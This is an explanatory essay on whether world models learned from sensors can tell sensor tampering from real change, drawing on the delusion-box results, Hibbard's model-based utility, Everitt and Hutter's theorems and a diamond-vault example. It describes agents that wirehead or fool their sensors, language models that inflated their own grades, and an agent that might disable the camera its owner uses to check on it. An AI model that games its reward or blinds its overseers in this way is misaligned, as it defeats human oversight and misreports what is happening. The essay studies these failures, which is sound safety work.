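# Can world models learned from an agent's own sensors distinguish sensor tampering from real change in the world?

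## What would it mean for an agent to tell a tampered sensor from a changed world?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent observes the world only through its sensors, and in most systems the reward depends on their readings. The agent can therefore get reward by doing its task, which leads to good readings, or by interfering with the sensors so that they give good readings anyway. This interference is called sensor tampering. An older term is wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat in order to activate a wire to the pleasure centres in their brains.

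As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed computing the agent's utility from the state of the world represented in its internal model, instead of from its observations. In current systems that internal model is often a *world model*, a neural network that learns from sensor readings and actions to predict what comes next. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on what the network learns. If the network represents only how the world looks through the sensors, a goal defined on the model is still a goal about appearances.

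The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step the world is in some *state* s. The agent takes an *action* a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The *observation* o is everything the agent's sensors deliver at that step. The *observation map* is the function from the full state to the observation. The full state includes the sensors themselves, any dirt on the lens and anything someone has hung in front of it.

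### The delusion box

The best-known formal version of the tampering problem comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment emits an observation o′, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives d(o′). The agent writes d itself, since each of its actions includes a program for the box as well as an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start d is the identity function, so observations reach the agent unchanged until it reprograms the box.

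Would a reward-maximising agent use it? Its observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, so it can program the box to deliver a constant 1. Write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to there being a delusion box at all, and r̄ for the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Then, per step:

- the value of using the box is more than P(DB) · 1, since the agent gets the full reward whenever the box exists;
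- the value of not using it is less than P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, which equals 1 − P(DB)(1 − r̄).

The second bound is generous to honest work, because it grants a perfect reward in every world that has no box. Even so, using the box wins as soon as

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. For an agent that expects 0.9, this threshold is about 0.91. As the expected reward r̄ approaches 1, the threshold approaches certainty, because the agent has almost nothing to gain by switching.

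The inequality does not show that any agent ever becomes that sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as the argument needs, and they give "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Within those limits, the result also applies to agents that do not seek reward. An agent whose goal is a particular string of observations will use the box to produce that string. An agent that aims only to predict its next observation correctly will also use the box, programming it to produce a sequence so regular that the agent cannot predict it wrongly. Of the four agents they consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers observations it cannot yet predict, avoids constant use of the box.

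Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a version without the uncertainty about the box. The agent's reward depends on the observation, while the designer cares about an intended reward that depends on the state. Suppose that a tampering action, available in every state, always brings the maximum observed reward of 1, and that any action that works only through the task brings at most r < 1 on average. Tampering then beats every task action by at least 1 − r on average. An agent that does the task can't make up this difference later, because a tampering agent gets the maximum reward at every later step too.

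Africa and Ting also tried this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using each model's own grade of its answer as its reward. On summarisation, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external grader. This is the easiest kind of tampering, because the model writes the number that becomes its reward and doesn't need to reach a sensor or learn how it works. Tampering didn't always stop the model from doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right.

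The reward-maximising agent uses the delusion box because it has correctly concluded that the box exists, not because it has fooled itself. It needs to overwrite only the reward. The rest of its observation can pass through unchanged, so the agent may still learn accurately what is happening in the inner environment. An agent can therefore distinguish a tampered sensor from a changed world without error and still tamper with its own sensors.

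### How a world model learns

Ring and Orseau's agents weigh every computable environment that fits their history, which no real computer can do. Practical agents instead learn a single world model, usually with one of two families of training methods. Both families have an *encoder*, which turns observations into internal variables called *latents*, and both learn to predict how the latents change when the agent acts. They differ in how they keep the latents informative.

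Dreamer, a series of agents from Google DeepMind and university collaborators, relies on reconstruction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third generation. At each step the model does the following:

1. A recurrent network updates a running memory h from the previous memory, the previous latent and the previous action.
2. The encoder combines h with the new observation o and produces the latent z.
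3. A dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone, without access to o.
4. A decoder rebuilds o from h and z, and two further predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues.

Training adjusts all these parts together to reduce three losses. The prediction loss is large when the model assigns low probability to the observation, reward or continuation signal that actually occurred. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's guess towards the encoder's latent. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder's latent towards the guess, which makes latents easier to predict. Reducing the last two losses too far would produce latents that are trivial to predict because they contain almost nothing about the input. Hafner and colleagues prevent this by switching both off whenever the gap between guess and latent falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training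 concentrates on the prediction loss.

The agent then learns how to act from imagined sequences, which the world model generates by predicting up to 16 steps from latents of real past observations. An actor network learns to choose actions in these sequences, and a critic network learns to estimate the return. The reward in them comes from the reward predictor. A function from latents to reward is a *reward readout*, and Dreamer's is trained on the rewards that the agent received in the past.

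A later version trains the same components in separate stages. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train an encoder and decoder on video with parts of the images masked out. They then freeze both and train a second network to predict the encoder's latents given actions. They add a reward readout and improve the agent's behaviour inside the model only after these two stages.

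The other family, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), has no decoder and predicts the next latent without rebuilding the image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example. Its encoder maps a single camera frame to a latent, zₜ = enc(oₜ), and its predictor takes that latent and the action and predicts the next latent, ẑₜ₊₁. The loss is the squared distance between ẑₜ₊₁ and zₜ₊₁, the latent that the encoder computes from the next frame. The training data are recorded frames and actions, without rewards.

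With this loss alone, the encoder can make every prediction perfect but useless by mapping all frames to the same point, because it also produces the target. Researchers call this collapse. The prediction-seeking agent with the delusion box similarly gets its predictions right by making its input easy to predict, but collapse happens inside the network. To prevent it, Maes and colleagues add a second term that pushes the distribution of latents towards a Gaussian, which rules out a single point. According to *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), predicting the next latent has become the standard way to learn a world model without reconstruction, and every such model adds some mechanism against collapse.

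In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) instead use a slowly updated copy of the encoder to supply the targets. They pretrained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. Their robot arms picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. To set a goal, they showed the model a picture of the desired outcome. The planner encodes the picture and searches for actions whose predicted latent is closest to that encoding. LeWorldModel also takes its goal as an image and plans in much the same way.

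The two families overlap. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), for example, keeps Dreamer's recurrent memory but predicts the next internal representation instead of reconstructing the input. For tampering, the more important difference is memory. LeWorldModel's encoder receives one frame, so two situations that produce the same frame also produce the same latent. Only the predictor, which receives a short history of latents, can treat them differently. Dreamer's h runs through the whole episode and can act as a *belief state*, a summary of past observations and actions that suffices for the model's predictions.

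The losses in all these families contain observations, actions, sometimes rewards, and latents that an encoder computes from observations. None of them contains the state of the world. A network may come to represent the state because doing so improves its predictions, but no term in the loss compares its latents with the state or increases when the latents describe only the observations.

### Tampering is also a change in the world

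Someone who tapes a photograph over a camera lens has changed the world. The photograph is a physical object with a position, and a good model of the room should include it. So it is not obvious how tampering differs from real change.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case much like that of an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the observation map, the function from the full state to what the agent observes, has not changed. If the state includes the sensors, even cutting the camera's cable only moves the world to another state, which the same function maps to a blank image. Defining tampering as a change in the observation map would then miss every case.

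Everitt and colleagues define sensor tampering by the relationship between observations and the features of the state that matter to the task. Some variation in that relationship is fine, such as the change in view when the agent turns its head. The state can be split into x, the facts the task is about, and c, everything else, including the camera and whatever is in front of it. The observation is then a function O(x, c), and c determines how the observation depends on x. *Sensor tampering* is an action that changes c so that this dependence falls outside the range the designer intended.

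They also loosely suggest a way to check the dependence, which is to change the relevant fact and see whether the observation changes a moment later. If the object behind the photograph is removed, the image stays the same.

Their example is a small grid where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area and gets a reward for each diamond it observes there. The agent sees only four tiles at a time. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays in view wherever the agent goes. It earns the most observed reward by filling all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

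In Africa and Ting's formalism, an action is task-focused if it affects the observation only through the next state. This test works for a manipulation that lasts one step. But a camera that stays blocked is part of the next state, so blocking it would also count as task-focused. The test has to distinguish changes to x from changes to c within the state.

The line between tampering and real change depends on the agent's task. For a robot whose job is to keep lenses clear, the photograph over the lens is the fact it should detect, but for a robot that guards what the camera is watching, the same photograph is tampering. Neither physics nor the sensor data determines which description to use. The question of whether the agent can tell tampering from real change is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which facts count and how much the view of them may vary.

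The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes another case, in which a robber swaps a diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, without touching the camera. If x is the whereabouts of the original diamond, the image no longer depends on x, just as if a photograph covered the lens. But if the owner only wanted something sparkling in the vault, nothing has gone wrong.

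### The vault

The diamond in the vault is a standard example in this literature. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. If we train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted images look good, some of the actions we find will tamper with the cameras. A much smaller version of the example is enough here.

One camera watches the vault and shows either "present" or "absent". The diamond starts inside. At each step the agent takes one of three actions:

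- **Wait.** This costs nothing, and a thief takes the diamond, if it is still there, with probability 0.1.
- **Guard.** This prevents theft during that step and costs 0.05.
- **Tamper.** This costs nothing and makes the camera show "present" from then on, whatever the vault contains. It does nothing to stop the thief.

Because a stolen diamond does not come back, the state consists of two facts: whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the camera is working or stuck. The task is about the diamond, so the diamond is x and the camera's condition belongs to c. The designer intended the image to depend only on where the diamond is, as it does when the camera works. Of the four possible states, only a stolen diamond with a working camera produces the image "absent". The other three all produce the same image.

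In this setting the question about tampering and real change comes apart into three.

To notice that its sensor has changed, the agent would need a model whose latents differ between a working camera and a stuck one, even when both produce the same image showing "present".

An agent could notice that its camera feed is false without knowing where the diamond is, just as a person can realise that a clock has stopped without learning the time. To track the diamond while the feed is false, the agent's latents would have to vary with the diamond's actual location, or at least encode the right probability that it is still there, even though no image depends on it.

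An agent's reward could also depend on the diamond's image rather than on the diamond, even if its model represents the camera and the diamond separately and correctly. This would happen if the reward readout responded to the latents that predict the image. The agent would then be like Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, which uses the delusion box because it models the box accurately.

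## Why should a utility defined on a model's states stop an agent from fooling its sensors?

Suppose the agent's model does represent the diamond and the camera separately, and its goal refers to the diamond. Hibbard argued that such an agent would not tamper with its sensors, and he built two small examples to show it. He drew the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about how they were rather than what he could see or hear at that moment, so goggles that showed him happy dogs would have been no use to him.

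### From history to model to utility

Hibbard computes utility in two steps. Let h be the agent's history, meaning every action it has taken and every observation it has received. The candidate models are programs that take in the actions and produce observations, partly at random. The agent picks the program

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · ρ(q), with ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|).

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior ρ(q), so a longer program wins only if it predicts enough better to make up for its lower prior. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program three bits longer loses to it even if it predicts all three observations with certainty,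 because its prior is only 1/8 as large, and 1/8 = 0.125 is less than 0.128.

The chosen program also has internal states, which it computes with but does not output. Write z for one possible sequence of these states up to the present. Many such sequences usually fit the same history, so Hibbard averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, λ(h)) · u_λ(h, z).

If the utility depends on a single yes-or-no variable at the current step, the sum has only two terms. In the vault, let the utility be 1 when the diamond is inside and 0 when it is gone, and ignore the cost of guarding for now. Then u(h) is the probability that the diamond is still inside, given everything the agent has done and seen. An agent that waits three times and sees "present" each time has a utility of 1. An agent that tampers and then waits twice sees the same three images, but its utility is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

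The two histories differ only in their actions. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents compute utility from observations alone, so they would score the two histories equally. Hibbard's utility is still a function of the history, but it includes actions, which the agent needs to allow for having blinded itself. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extended AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments, from rewards to any continuous utility function of the history. They proved that an optimal policy exists for every such function, which leaves open which function to choose.

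### A cycle that runs on behind the sensors

The environment in Hibbard's first example has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is the exclusive-or of the previous r and v, which means that it is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. With probability 0.01, however, s comes out the wrong way round. Without these errors the variables go through a cycle of seven steps:

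| Step | s (observed) | r (never observed) | v (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An error moves the system to another place in the cycle or, occasionally, to a state where all three variables are 0. The system stays in that state until the next error.

The agent has two sensor readings, which normally show s and v. It also has a switch, b. While b is on, the readings instead show two values that the agent chooses, so the switch works as a small delusion box. At each step the agent makes a guess, a. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals r, the variable it never sees, and 0 otherwise. None of its actions affects s, r or v.

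The agent only explores and fits models during a long training period, and acts on the utility just described afterwards. By then it should have noticed that its two current readings are not enough to predict the next two. The pair (1, 0) precedes (0, 0) at one point in the cycle and (1, 1) at another, so an adequate model needs some additional memory.

The agent can use the switch to find out where that memory has to be. Suppose it turns b on for steps 3, 4 and 5 and feeds itself zeros. When it turns b off again, the readings are usually (0, 1), just as they would have been at step 6 anyway. If the readings had held the agent's place in the cycle, the zeros would have erased it. A model that predicts this must therefore have separate variables for the world and for the readings. It needs at least three variables for the world, because two binary variables have only four joint values and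 the cycle has seven steps.

Hibbard then checked whether other, equally short rules would fit. He wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. He still calls this an argument rather than a proof, because the agent could be unlucky. For example, if the errors in s happened to coincide with certain guesses, the agent might learn a model in which its guesses cause the errors.

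### Why the agent leaves the switch off

With the right model, the agent's expected utility at each step is the probability that its guess is right. This is 0.5 if the agent knows nothing about r. While the switch is off, the agent can do better, because r is the previous value of s, which it has just seen. With the switch on, it must calculate s from older readings, and errors that it cannot see accumulate until its guess is right only half the time. Turning the switch on gains the agent nothing, because the readings do not appear in the utility. The agent therefore leaves the switch off, which is Hibbard's Proposition 3.

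Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives the share of correct guesses as 0.99 with the switch off and 0.5 with it permanently on. By his own equations, the first figure should be 1, since r copies s without noise. With that correction, overwriting a single step lowers the chance of a correct guess at the next step from 1 to 0.99 and gains the agent nothing.

Hibbard proves that the agent will not instead rewrite its utility function into one that the switch would satisfy, provided that it changes its decision rule only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor alter its program. The agent judges the rewrite by its present utility function, under which the rewrite is no improvement. The proof works for any utility function, so it gives model-based ones no special advantage. The book adds that when an agent keeps learning, updating its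 model also changes the utility function that depends on the model, and the agent might act to prevent those updates.

### What the example supplies by design

Much of this depends on how Hibbard set up the example. The overwriting is one of the agent's own actions, a single variable controls it, its effect is exact, and the agent can try it throughout training. A robot that can climb a ladder and tape a photograph over a camera lens has no single variable for doing so, and may never have done it during training. If someone else puts up the photograph, the robot's record of its own actions contains no sign of it.

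The overwriting is also reversible. When the true readings return, they show the cycle at the point it would have reached without the overwriting, and this is the agent's only evidence that the world carried on while the readings were false. In the vault, the camera stays stuck permanently, so the agent never gets this evidence. Everitt and colleagues also rely on reversibility when they apply belief-based rewards, their version of Hibbard's proposal, to the grid with fake diamonds. Their agent can later restore its view, so a model trained to predict observations does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds.

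Hibbard also assumes that the agent finds the most probable model. In the 2012 paper he knew of no algorithm for this, but the book shows that a finite search is enough. A program that lists the observations so far predicts them perfectly, and any longer program must score lower, so the agent only has to search up to that length. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the history, which makes the search impractical. Dreamer and LeWorldModel do not search over programs.

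Even a perfect search may not find the true model. Hibbard points out that if some shorter program gives every history the same probability as the true one, the agent will always prefer the shorter program. Longer histories don't help, because both programs assign them the same probabilities. This hardly matters for agents that only predict, but a model-based utility depends on the program's internal states, which can differ between two programs that make the same predictions.

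In the first example, this could go wrong if a model stored the exclusive-or of s and r instead of r. The model would predict every reading equally well, because r follows from s and the stored value. Its only disadvantage is that its rules are longer. Hibbard writes the utility function before the agent has learned a model, so he can't name one of the model's variables and instead describes r as the environment variable that neither reading shows. That description picks out r in the true model but the exclusive-or in the alternative, so an agent with the alternative model would accurately guess the wrong quantity.

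Hibbard accepts that such a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. He expects designers of real agents to know enough about the world to write descriptions that work. His example of a goal is that a particular person, John Smith, is healthy, and he leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, are less confident. If designers can't interpret the agent's internal representation, as with a neural network, they may find it very hard to write a good utility function for it.

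In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that his approach needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is true of gross errors, which tend to show up as soon as the agent acts on them. It does not cover a model that predicts every image correctly but has the wrong variable, or none, for what is behind the photograph, and an agent with such a model could perform well for years.

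### When does an agent need its sensors?

Hibbard also gives a reason that he expects to hold beyond his examples. Utility is an average over hidden states. To get a high average, the agent needs accurate estimates of those states, which require it to keep observing.

He allows an exception for deterministic environments. If s were never inverted, an agent that had once worked out its position in the cycle would always know r afterwards, and it would lose nothing by turning on the switch. He replies in the book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so agents can never predict it perfectly.

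But even in a universe full of randomness, a particular sensor reading can add nothing to what the agent already knows. In Hibbard's second example, for instance, a variable s takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent sees s through one reading, which it can overwrite, and its utility depends on predicting the next value. If the agent never overwrites the reading, Hibbard counts three predictions in four as certain and the fourth as a coin toss, for an average of 0.875, against 0.5 if it always overwrites. He concludes that the agent will not delude itself, but he compares only these two policies. The agent needs a true reading only once every four steps, when s changes. At the other three steps it already knows s and could overwrite the reading without making its predictions worse.

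Both examples also reward the agent for *knowing* something, since its utility depends on a correct guess. In most tasks the goal is to make something true, and knowledge matters only if it helps the agent choose better actions. In the vault, suppose the agent gets 1 for each step that ends with the diamond inside, minus 0.05 if it guards during that step. Guarding is then worth 0.95 per step. Tampering is worth 0.90 in the step when the agent does it, because the thief has a 10% chance of taking the diamond, and it leaves the agent worse off later. An agent with an accurate model will therefore guard at every step. If the utility depended on the image instead, tampering would yield 1 on every step, so the agent would prefer it to guarding from the start.

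So the model-based utility works in this case, but for a different reason than the one Hibbard gives. The agent avoids tampering because any step it spends tampering leaves the diamond unguarded. It doesn't need the camera, since a diamond it guards at every step can't go missing. The theft is random, but the agent removes the uncertainty by controlling the diamond instead of watching it. This can't happen in Hibbard's first example, where the agent's actions don't affect s, r or v.

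If the agent can tamper and guard in the same step without losing any utility, guarding is worth exactly 0.95 with or without tampering, and the agent is indifferent between a working camera and a stuck one. It has no motive to tamper, but it also has no motive to avoid tampering. If the camera's power use slightly reduced the agent's utility, the agent would disable it. The diamond would still be safe, but the owner, who may want to check on the agent, could no longer see into the vault.

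### The general theorem and its condition

Everitt and Hutter formalize the argument without assuming a particular environment. They write each state as a pair, s = (š, d). The *inner state* š is everything about the world except the tampering. The *delusion function* d turns the reward that a judge gives into the reward that the agent receives. It works like the function in Ring and Orseau's box, but acts only on the reward. Without tampering, d is the identity function, id.

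The agent makes a single decision. Let B(š, d | a) be the probability it assigns to ending up in state (š, d) after action a. The value of the action is the expected utility

V(a) = Σ_š Σ_d B(š, d | a) · u(š, d).

Suppose that the utility depends only on the inner state, so that u(š, d) = u(š) for every d. Then u(š) can move outside the sum over d, and adding up B(š, d | a) over all d leaves the probability of the inner state alone:

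V(a) = Σ_š u(š) · Σ_d B(š, d | a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š).

This is Theorem 22. The value no longer depends on the delusion function, so two actions that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard considers his own utility functions different in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

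The theorem shows only that the agent is indifferent to tampering. The agent makes just one decision, so it has no later use for a working sensor, and Hibbard's reason for protecting the sensor doesn't apply. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge this gap when they discuss another of their designs, an agent that may take only actions that keep its beliefs consistent. They write that this agent has no incentive to tamper but could still do so inadvertently, and that somebody else could tamper with its sensors. They think accidents are unlikely, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else. The guard in the vault also has no incentive to tamper, but the same two risks remain.

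Everything rests on the condition that u ignores d. Defining the utility on states does not guarantee this, because the state includes the sensor. In their Example 23, Everitt and Hutter define

u(š, d) = d(u′(š)),

where u′ is the reward that the judge would give. This is a perfectly good function of the state. It is also the reward the agent receives, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever d is the function that returns 1 for every input. An agent with this utility will tamper with its reward sensor for the same reason as an ordinary reward maximiser.

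A designer can restate any goal about observations as a goal about states, because the full state determines the image. For example, "the image shows the diamond" becomes a condition on states. In the vault, the state in which the diamond is gone and the camera is stuck on an image of it also meets that condition. Defining the utility on states therefore does not stop the agent from fooling its sensors unless the utility also leaves out the part of the state that describes the tampering.

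What if the utility leaves it out almost completely? Suppose that tampering can change the utility of any inner state by at most ε:

|u(š, d) − u(š, id)| ≤ ε for all š and d.

Theorem 25 then implies that V(a) is within ε of Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š, id), the value the action would have if tampering made no difference to utility. This follows from replacing each u(š, d) in the expected utility with u(š, id), which changes each term by at most ε times its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total changes by at most ε.

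Whether ε is small enough depends on how much better the honest action is. In a single step in the vault, guarding is worth 0.95 and tampering 0.90. If the utility function adds a bonus of 0.04 for a stuck camera, tampering is worth 0.94 and the agent still guards. With a bonus of 0.06, tampering is worth 0.96 and the agent tampers. The bound must also hold for every kind of tampering the agent can do. A utility function fitted to examples may meet the bound on those examples but miss it by a wide margin on a kind of tampering that nobody has tried.

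Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest a way to keep ε small. The designer describes the state as a long string and defines utility as the sum of one simple function over every short stretch of it. Tampering that affects only a few stretches can then change only a few terms of the sum. For this to work, the string has to be laid out like the world, and the designer has to care about all parts of the world about equally. The method might suit someone who wants as many happy people as possible, wherever they live, but it does not suit the owner of the vault, who cares about one diamond in one place.

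Theorem 22 also takes the agent's beliefs as given. B is the agent's own probability distribution, and š is whatever its model uses to represent the inner state. Suppose a model has a variable that its designers labelled "diamond" but that came to follow the image during training. The designers define utility on this variable alone, so the theorem's condition holds. But the agent is certain that the variable will be 1 after it tampers. For a single step, it therefore values tampering at 1 and guarding at 0.95, and it tampers without contradicting the theorem.

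## When does learning to predict observations force a model to represent the world behind a tampered sensor?

A model whose "diamond" variable follows the image is wrong about the diamond, but training corrects this error only if it eventually makes the model predict an image less accurately.

Two states s and s′ are *predictively equivalent* if they give the same probabilities to all future observations under every course of action:

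P(o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ) for every n and all actions and observations.

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) applies the same condition to histories, since an agent never sees the state itself. Two histories are equivalent if they imply the same predictions whatever the agent does next.

Suppose one model merges two equivalent states, another keeps them separate, and both are otherwise perfect. Like Hibbard's equally predictive programs, they assign the same probability to every sequence of observations, so they have the same loss on any data set. The same is true of models like LeWorldModel that predict latents instead of images, because the encoder computes the target latents from observations. Something other than the loss must therefore determine whether a model merges equivalent states or keeps them separate.

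### Three versions of the vault

In the vault, the agent could wait, guard or tamper. We now add a fourth action, *clear*, which removes the false feed and makes the camera work again but does not stop the thief, who still takes an unguarded diamond with probability 0.1 per step. The table gives the probability that the next image shows "present". It omits tampering because that produces "present" from every state.

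| State | Wait | Guard | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond inside, camera working | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond inside, camera stuck | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Diamond gone, camera stuck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so no two states are equivalent. Suppose the agent tampers, waits three times and then clears the camera. The thief has had five chances, so the camera shows the diamond with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent had guarded instead of waiting, the thief would have had only two chances, and the probability would be 0.81. In both cases the agent sees the same four images before it clears the camera. A model can get both predictions right only by tracking the diamond, even though none of those images depends on it. The same is true of Hibbard's seven-step cycle, because the true readings come back.

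The model also needs a long memory. Once the tampering is no longer in the short history that LeWorldModel's predictor receives, a stuck camera looks just like a working one pointed at a diamond.

If the false feed is permanent, the "clear" column disappears. The two rows with a stuck camera are then identical, and since the camera stays stuck, so are all later images. "Present behind the feed" and "absent behind the feed" therefore lead to the same predictions, which leaves three predictively distinct states. A model can predict perfectly with a single state for "camera stuck", which represents that the feed is false but not whether the diamond is there.

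If the feed stays permanent and the thief is also removed, each 0.9 in the table becomes 1, so a working camera in front of a diamond has the same row as a stuck camera. An agent that only waits sees "present" forever in either case, and guarding doesn't help. Perfect prediction no longer requires distinguishing a true image of the diamond from a false one.

An action that moves the diamond would make the two states distinguishable again. If the agent carries the diamond out, a working camera shows "absent" and a stuck one does not. Whether two states are equivalent therefore depends on what the agent can do or, for a learned model, on what the agent did while gathering the training data. Recordings in which nobody ever clears a camera are the same as recordings of a permanent feed.

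### A state made of predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced predictive state representations in 2001 as a way to model a system without hidden states. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) gives the general theory. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "wait, then see 'present'". Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. Singh and colleagues arrange all predictions in an infinite matrix with a row for every history and a column for every test. They treat this matrix as the system itself, since it contains everything anyone could learn by acting and observing.

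If the matrix has rank k, every column is a weighted sum of the columns for k *core tests*, so the other columns are redundant. The model's state is then a list of k probabilities, all about things the agent could observe.

Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP with k hidden states produces a matrix of rank at most k, because each row is an average over the hidden states, weighted by their probability given the history. The rank can be lower than k, as it is in some versions of the vault. With a removable feed, the rank is four, the same as the number of states. With a permanent feed, it is three, and the tests "wait, see 'present'", "wait, see 'absent'" and "guard, see 'present'" suffice. Without the thief, it falls to one, because the diamond starts inside and every image shows "present".

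So observations determine the matrix, but not the hidden states behind it. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, trace this identification problem in statistics to 1957. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions. If two such models give the same probabilities to all sequences of observations, no amount of data can distinguish them. Renaming a model's hidden states or adding dummy ones produces an equivalent model. Zubia and Jansen prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a given model is unique within a stated class, but that the problem is coNP-hard even for simple classes, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Theorems showing that hidden variables can be recovered rely on further assumptions about the world or the data.

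Many models fit the observations equally well for the vault with a permanent feed. In one, the thief carries on as before behind the feed. In others, he stops or comes five times as often. The smallest model doesn't include a diamond behind the feed.

Rosas and colleagues consider models whose state contains only information from the past, as any state that an agent computes from its own history must. They show that merging the states that behave alike turns every such model into the same minimal one, apart from the names of its states. A learner that looks for the fewest states will therefore stop representing the diamond once the camera is permanently stuck. That is harmless as long as the model only has to predict images. But according to *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), the original predictive state representations struggle to model future rewards, and a reward for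 keeping the real diamond safe would be an example.

### How weak the training signal can be

With a removable feed, the data do demand that a model track the diamond. How strongly?

Compare the correct model with one that believes the false images. Just before the agent clears the camera, the believing model takes the last "present" at face value. It allows for one more chance of theft and predicts 0.9, where the correct prediction is 0.59. Its expected extra loss is

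0.59 · ln(0.59 / 0.9) + 0.41 · ln(0.41 / 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats.

This extra loss is about the same as the loss that even a perfect model incurs on a single ordinary step of waiting, when it can't predict whether the thief will come. The ordinary loss recurs at every such step, but the extra loss arises only when a false feed is removed. If that happens once in 10,000 steps, treating the false images as real adds an average of about 0.00003 nats per step. Longer deceptions add more loss, but never more than 2.3 nats per removal.

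After about nine removals, or 90,000 steps, the data still favour the correct model by roughly 20 to 1, so a statistician comparing the two models could easily choose between them. A neural network in training, however, makes small adjustments to reduce many errors at once instead of comparing two finished models. Learning almost any other detail of the image will reduce its error more, and more often.

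### Would the simplest model keep the diamond?

When models that represent the diamond and models that don't have equal or nearly equal loss, the learner's other biases determine which kind it learns. A bias toward simple models may still lead it to represent the diamond behind a tampered sensor.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, illustrates the argument with a photon. Someone sends it towards an empty region of space, and the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually carries it too far away to ever affect the sender again. No observation could then show the sender whether it still exists. But a theory in which it vanishes at that moment needs an additional law, and additional laws count against a theory in a way that additional stuff obeying the same laws does not. Yudkowsky calls the surviving photon an *implied* invisible, because its existence follows from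 laws that the sender has tested on visible things. An *additional* invisible, such as a speck of dust that happens to absorb the photon, would need separate support.

An agent that watched the diamond through a working camera has learned that the diamond stays put unless the thief takes it. That rule doesn't involve the camera, so a model would need an added exception to make the diamond freeze or disappear behind the feed. The shortest model may therefore still give a probability of 0.59 that the diamond is there after five chances of theft, even if the feed is permanent and no future image depends on the diamond.

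The vault is too small an example to show this clearly. A program with the states "inside", "gone" and "stuck" is about as short as one with separate variables for the diamond and the camera. Separate variables save more length as more objects obey the same law. In a building with a thousand objects and one blocked camera, a single law for all the objects is much shorter than a law with an exception for those the camera can't see.

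I'd call this a good argument for the existence of a diamond variable, and a poor one for its accuracy. —

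## What has been proved about recovering hidden variables from observations and actions?

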